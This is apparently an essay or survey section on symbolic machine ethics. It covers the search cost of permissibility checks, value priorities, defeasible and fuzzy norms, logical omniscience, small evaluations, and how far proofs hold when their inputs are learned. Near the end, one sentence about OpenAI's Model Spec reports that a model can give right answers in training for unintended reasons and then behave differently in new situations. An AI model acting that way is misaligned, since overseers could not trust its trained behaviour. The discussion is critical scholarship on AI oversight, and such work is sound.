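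In one puzzle, the ordinary planner took at most 0.003 seconds to find a five-action solution that killed a cat. The shortest permissible solution found had 22 actions. The table gives search times for two versions of the program, one that checked only finished plans and one that also checked unfinished ones. The ranges cover two ways of guiding the search.

| Puzzle | Ignores harm | Checks finished plans | Also checks unfinished plans |
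|---|---|---|---|
| A cat in the way | 0.001–0.003 s | 0.2–0.6 s | about 0.3 s |
| The same, plus a train crash nobody can prevent | 0.001–0.003 s | 809–851 s | over an hour |

Checking finished plans was at least a thousand times slower in the second puzzle, where the crash can't be prevented. In the first puzzle, a good plan ends with no harm, so the program can approve it at once. In the second, every plan ends with a crash, and the program has to confirm that the player did not cause it. For a plan with 22 actions, that means checking about 4.2 million combinations of skipped actions. A robot that arrives at an accident would face the same problem, because there will be some harm whatever it does.

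These tests had no unknown facts. A robot that had to repeat the check in thousands of K-alternatives could take far longer.

### Making the problem smaller

Designers can limit the language. If a theory mentions only a finite list of objects, every question about a given plan is decidable. Engesser and Ciabattoni restrict norms to the agent's own beliefs, which lets a MaxSAT solver compute the answers. Similar limits help with probabilities. Stenseke notes that calculating them exactly is intractable for causal networks in general, but fast when the causes form a simple chain. If the actual causes do not form a chain, a program that assumes they do will calculate probabilities for the wrong causal model.

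Limiting the length of plans also makes them easier to check. If the alternatives can have at most 20 actions, any better plan is a short counterexample, so the complexity of checking a plan against utilitarianism drops from PSPACE to co-NP. But in Benninger's cat puzzle, a planner with that limit would have missed the 22-action solution and could have reported that every way of reaching the goal was impermissible.

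Another option is to translate the problem into a form that existing tools can handle, as Claßen and Delgrande do with duties. Hofmann compares two ways of fitting a robot's plan to its hardware, for example by turning on a camera early enough for it to start up. The first handled any Golog program but scaled poorly. The second scaled well, but it needed simplifying assumptions to translate the task into a standard problem for which efficient tools exist.

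Translation can change the verdict. Benninger's planner stored each move with its starting square, such as "move right from square 2 to square 3". If the program skipped an earlier move to test whether a harm was avoidable, the player was not on square 2, so the later move became impossible and was dropped too. The program could then miss a harmless alternative and approve a plan that broke the principle. Replacing the action with a plain "move right" fixed this in a small example, but increased the puzzle's translation time from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

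A designer can also let an ordinary planner or a person propose plans and use the ethical program only to check them, as Limarga and colleagues do with their principles. Benninger's simplest version also worked this way, and in the cat puzzle it checked as many as 1,778 candidate plans in about 0.6 seconds. It could reject most bad plans quickly because doing nothing would have avoided the harm. Checking is also easy under Limarga and colleagues' Hedonism, which ignores the other plans. It saves much less work under utilitarianism, because approving even a one-action plan requires showing that no better plan was possible.

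## What the designer and the world must supply

A faster computer would shorten a robot's search for a permissible plan, but someone would still have to specify whether an injury matters more than a damaged building. In the burning building example, Limarga and colleagues had to choose weights for people and property before they could compare plans on both. Many objections to symbolic machine ethics concern inputs like these weights, which the reasoning needs but cannot produce.

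### Where the values come from

Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, tested how much of a moral choice the logic can settle by itself. A murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and you can lie or tell the truth. Ganascia writes this in answer set programming, with one rule that makes lying bad and another that makes murder bad. The solver returns the lie in half of its solutions and the truth, which leads to the murder, in the other half. To get only the lie, the designer has to add a line stating that a lie is better than a murder. Ganascia acknowledges that no general principle in the program justifies that line.

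Two other versions of the program try to do without it. One follows Immanuel Kant, who held that you may act only on a rule that everyone could adopt. If everyone claimed a right to lie, nobody could trust anybody, so you must tell the murderer the truth. (The printed rule has one "not" too many. It makes a world ideal if somebody in it is untrustworthy, which would forbid the truth instead.)

The other version follows Kant's critic Benjamin Constant, who thought that some people do not deserve the truth. In the program, the murderer does not deserve it if the consequences of telling the truth are worse than a lie. The solver then returns only the lie, although no line ranks lies above murders. But the value judgement has only moved to Constant's rule. The original rules make murder and lying each worse than the other, and Constant's rule uses only the comparison that makes murder worse.

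Designers can at least record such judgements where people will find them. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) uses a table that gives each ethical property a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The paper's program compares two actions by counting the properties each one violates at the highest priority, then at the next, until it finds a difference. If an attacker asks where someone is, answering truthfully violates the protection of life and lying violates only truthfulness, so the program selects the lie. The designer does not have to write an exception to truthfulness, and the program can still report that the lie violated it. If two actions violate exactly the same properties, the program reports a tie and a person can decide.

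With a priority order, the designer doesn't have to say how many injuries equal a lost building, but the program can then ignore numbers that matter. In Drechsler and Plump's program, an action either violates the protection of life or does not, however many people it kills. Suppose a car has to kill either one pedestrian ahead or two on the side road, and it can keep its promise to get its passenger to an appointment only by taking the side road. The two actions tie on life and on serious harm, so the choice depends on keeping commitments, which has a priority of 30, and the car takes the side road, killing two people instead of one.

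Drechsler and Plump's table also makes non-discrimination a hard rule, which outranks every priority, but protecting life is not a hard rule. If a care robot could save some residents only by choosing them by age, and the designer counted this as discrimination, the program would let them all die. The table is only an illustration, and changing one word would fix the problem, but to notice it, someone has to read the table with a case like this in mind.

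The logic supplies no values, but neither does any other method. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public description of how its language models should behave. It argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields like mathematics, where success is objective, but does not determine which trade-offs to make between values. A symbolic program has the advantage that people can see the trade-off and dispute it.

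### Exceptions that nobody listed

In classical logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion. Duties do not behave like this. A care robot should open a resident's door when she asks, but not if the corridor is full of smoke. In non-monotonic reasoning, a new fact can withdraw an earlier conclusion. *Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus* uses it because the preconditions for acting well vary from case to case. In answer set programming, the designer could write:

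```
open :- asked, not smoke.
```

The expression "not smoke" is true if the program cannot prove that there is smoke. Given only the fact that the resident asked, the program derives that the robot should open the door. If we add the fact that there is smoke, it no longer derives this.

With this kind of "not", anything the robot has not found to be true counts as false, so a robot with a broken smoke detector would open the door. Answer set programming also has a stricter negation, which requires proof that there is no smoke, so the robot would keep the door shut. The designer faces the same choice with the car, which could swerve unless it knew the side road was occupied, or swerve only if it knew the road was clear.

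In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, written for a 2021 workshop on computational machine ethics, Dennis and Perea del Olmo separate general rules from their exceptions. A defeasible rule applies unless something stronger contradicts it. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. The designer also states which rules override others.

One case study uses Covid-19 guidance that people ought to get vaccinated and wear a face mask, and that anyone unvaccinated ought to stay away from work and the pub. Ms C and Ms L are both unvaccinated, but Ms C is a key worker and has a medical reason to avoid the vaccine. The program derives that both women ought to wear a mask and avoid the pub, and that Ms L also ought to get vaccinated and stay away from work. The rule about key workers is a defeater, so it lifts the ban on going to work without creating a duty to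 go. A designer can add an exception like this without editing the general rule, which is useful when guidance changes quickly.

The other case concerns Mrs A, who is 88 and severely anaemic. She may have stomach bleeding that will kill her unless the doctors treat it, but she refuses any examination.

| Facts in the program | What the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| Mrs A is anaemic | get consent, examine her, treat her, consult her next of kin |
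| She is anaemic and refuses treatment | the same |
| She is anaemic, refuses treatment and has a living will | nothing |

Mrs A's refusal has no effect in the second row because one of the rules implies that anaemic patients are not in their right mind. Only a living will overrides this rule. If a doctor talks to her and finds that she understands her decision, the program needs another exception. The designer can add it in a single line, but has to think of it first.

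In the last row, the rule about refusing treatment is a defeater, so it cancels the duty to treat Mrs A without creating a duty not to treat her. A planner that is allowed to do anything not explicitly forbidden could then treat her against her will. If the designer made the rule defeasible instead, the program could derive a prohibition on treating her.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo report that their logic does not handle sequences of actions well. The logic implies that the doctor ought to get consent and ought to examine Mrs A, but not that consent comes first or that the examination depends on her answer. The situation calculus can express both, with a precondition axiom for the examination and a plan that branches on her answer.

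Their logic also cannot infer a duty to take the means to an obligatory end. For example, if a government ought to enable international travel and vaccine passports would enable it, the program does not derive a duty to introduce them. Dennis and Perea del Olmo want a logic that allows this inference. However, a rule making every sufficient means obligatory would require too much, since abolishing all border checks would also enable travel. A planner that finds the possible means and compares them would be safer.

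People often state exceptions one at a time, as their lives change. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, have a program work out what a person currently permits from everything she has said so far. By default, it shares nothing. The table shows how it handles some instructions from a user called Karli:

| Earlier statement | Later statement | What the program may share |
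|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | her prescriptions, with her husband |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my medical records | nothing |
| You may share my medical records | Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | everything except her prescriptions with her husband |
| You may share my medical records | Do not upset my husband | anything that would not upset him |

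In the second row, the program cannot determine whether Karli changed her mind or forgot about her children. In the last row, the ban applies only if the program can prove that sharing something would upset her husband. If it has no information about his feelings, it may share everything, which is the same problem with "not" as before.

Non-monotonic logic makes it easy to correct a rule once someone notices an exception, but it doesn't find the exceptions, so the first person to encounter one may still be harmed. A priority order does somewhat better because it also resolves conflicts the designer never imagined, provided the table lists both conflicting properties.

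### Possibilities without a name

K-alternatives can differ only in ways that the designer's symbols can express. Suppose a resident's room contains an oxygen cylinder that could explode in a fire, but the theory has no fluent for oxygen cylinders. The robot then has no K-alternative in which leaving her room until last causes an explosion, so by the definition of knowledge, it "knows" that her room will not explode. It also cannot represent its ignorance, because the formula ¬Knows(Cylinder, s) requires the missing symbol, so the rule "check first if you do not know" never applies to the cylinder.

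The robot can detect some gaps in its theory. If a reading fits none of its K-alternatives, the set becomes empty, and the designer can program the robot to treat this as a sign that the theory is wrong and call for help. But a cylinder behind a closed door affects no reading until it explodes. Missing symbols are therefore harder to deal with than missing exceptions, which the designer can write down once somebody notices a bad verdict.

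Even the right symbols have to be connected to the world, because a camera records patterns of light, not pedestrians or harm. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that can either pressure a user with misleading emotional appeals or present the facts and let the user decide. Their program correctly selects the second option, but only because its input already labels the first as manipulative. If that label is wrong, the program can choose manipulation even when its reasoning contains no errors.

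Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, work out how a robot could apply such labels for one rule. Under this rule, a care robot should open the curtains when a resident asks, unless she is undressed. If she is highly distressed, it should open them even then. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

The resident gives each type of garment a score and sets a threshold for being dressed, in this case 0.8. A T-shirt scores 0.4 and trousers 0.5, so a resident wearing both has a total of 0.9 and is dressed. But the printed procedure classifies her as undressed. It allows one step per garment but needs two, so it stops after the trousers. If she also put on socks, it would have a third step, in which it would add the T-shirt and classify her as dressed.

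The program measures distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each rule links a combination of these to low, medium or high distress, which count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The program averages these numbers, giving more weight to the rules that fit her readings best. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold for "highly distressed" at 0.6 because they think high distress outweighs medium distress above that value. In the worked example the average is 0.635, so the robot would open the curtains even if she were undressed.

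But the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.65. If only medium and high rules apply, an average of 0.635 means the high rules have 45% of the weight and the medium rules 55%, so by Assadi and Inverardi's own reasoning, the curtains should stay closed.

The heart rate categories are also questionable. For a 40-year-old, "medium" is 90 to 153 beats per minute, and only rates above 180 are fully "high". These are standard figures for exercise, where 180 is the estimated maximum at that age and 90 to 153 is the target range. A resident lying in bed with a heart rate of 150 would therefore count as "medium".

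A proof that the robot follows the curtain rule would not reveal these problems, because the proof takes "dressed" and "highly distressed" as given. Fuzzy degrees do not measure uncertainty, since a resident in a nightgown may be dressed to degree 0.8 even when the robot sees her perfectly. If the robot cannot tell what she is wearing, it needs K-alternatives or degrees of belief.

### Knowing everything that follows

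Logical omniscience is the idealisation that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. It can lead to absurd verdicts about blame.

Suppose a child is locked in a safe, and the combination is the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number engraved on the door. A bystander can read the number and knows how the owner chose the combination. If the theory includes arithmetic, the same combination is correct in every K-alternative, so the bystander knows it by definition. The bystander would then be to blame under any theory in which anyone who knew the combination and left the safe shut is to blame, although nobody could factor the number in time.

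The theory also leaves out the time that thinking takes. Only actions change what an agent knows, and working something out is not an action. If a robot gets a sensor reading and then spends a minute computing what it implies, its K-alternatives do not change during that minute. The theory cannot represent that the robot is still thinking, so it cannot specify when the robot ought to stop thinking and act.

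A designer could reply that the definition describes what the agent's information implies, whether or not the agent has worked it out. This standard is reasonable for checking a plan in advance, because a plan that breaks a duty is just as bad if the breach is hard to find, but it is too strict for assigning blame. The designer could treat computation as an action that takes time and record its results in a fluent, much as Scherl's theory records the evidence for what an agent knows. Investigators could then check whether the robot had derived that its plan would cause harm, or had a reason and enough time to do so.

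### Small dilemmas and real trials

Most of the evidence comes from cases the researchers wrote themselves. *Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus* uses a few standard scenarios, Drechsler and Plump give five short examples, and Assadi and Inverardi work through one rule without testing it on a robot or with residents. Such cases can show that a program gives the verdict its designer intended, but not how often it would go wrong in cases the designer did not anticipate.

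Olson and colleagues ran a much larger test, giving a chatbot they had built 1,536 artificial dialogues that covered the possible conflicts between two privacy instructions. In one, Plato forbids the chatbot to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then permits it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say." The chatbot answered every dialogue correctly. But Olson and colleagues also wrote the correct answers, so the result shows that the chatbot follows their rules, but not whether people like Plato would agree with those rules. They also tested only one kind of action, sharing preferences.

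Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson tested GenEth, a program that learns from ethicists' verdicts on example cases how to rank duties, by giving five outside ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. However, about 60% of the questions came from cases that the program had learned from, so agreement would probably be lower on new cases.

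Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested a physical robot in 2014. It simulated the results of its possible moves and tried to keep another robot, which stood in for a person, from rolling into a hole. It succeeded when there was one robot to save. With two, it saved neither in 14 of 33 runs, often because it kept switching between them. A written dilemma would not have revealed this failure, because it has the robot choose only once, with no time limit.

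### Judgement in place of rules

Developers of language models also face situations that no rule covers. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it wants its models to do more than interpret specific instructions because, as they take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values. This understanding is meant to help them use good judgement where the instructions give no guidance, while remaining subject to human oversight.

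In one of the new Spec's examples, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old email shows the user has a severe peanut allergy. The model should mention the allergy and offer to add a note to the order. A symbolic agent would do this only if its designer had included allergies, food orders and a rule connecting them. The Spec also warns against models privately deciding what someone really wants, so the model should ask before adding the note.

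The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. OpenAI acknowledges in its March article that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The company also said, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

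OpenAI still uses explicit rules. It argued in its March article that they let people debate a model's intended behaviour, check whether the model complies and revise the rules in public. Symbolic methods offer much the same advantages, but people can prove that a symbolic program follows its rules, while OpenAI has to test whether training has taught a model to do so.

### What a proof covers when its inputs are learned

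A designer could use a learned system to handle language and perception, and a symbolic program to check the resulting plans. Drechsler and Plump propose that a language model draft formal rules from policy documents. Other software would check the drafts for contradictions and redundancy, and experts would approve them. They have not built this system. Olson and colleagues turn English instructions into logic, but their purpose-built language system handles only a limited range of sentences.

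Automatic checks would miss a rule that is consistent but doesn't mean what its designer intended. For example, one of Drechsler and Plump's rules is meant to require assistance within two steps after a robot detects a threat to someone's life. They write it in the style of PSL, a standard language for specifying hardware. The operator they use, next_a, requires assistance at both steps, so a robot that finished helping at the first step would break the rule. PSL has another operator, next_e, for "at least one step".

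Even if the rules are right, a proof about the symbolic program guarantees its behaviour only when the facts it receives are right. Suppose the proof shows that the program never breaks a duty when its facts are correct, and an image classifier supplies ten facts for each decision. If the classifier gets each fact wrong 1% of the time in testing, at most 10% of decisions will rely on a wrong fact, and the robot can break a duty only in those decisions. This 10% limit on breaches holds only if the classifier is as accurate in use as it was in testing.

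A planner can make such errors more harmful, because the more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that the classifier mistakes for harmless. Suppose 100 harmful plans are faster than any harmless one, and the classifier independently mistakes each for harmless with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one is misclassified is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and if one is, a planner that chooses the fastest plan classified as harmless will choose a harmful one.

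Proofs are more useful when they concern things the computer records. Drechsler and Plump think it is unrealistic to verify everything inside a language model, and recommend specifying the points where it uses tools or memory. One of their rules requires authorisation before any dangerous action. In the burning building example, the designer could apply this rule to the command that opens the carbon dioxide valve. A proof that the robot never sends the command without authorisation would not depend on whether its camera can recognise people. Whoever authorises the command would still have to find out whether anyone was upstairs.
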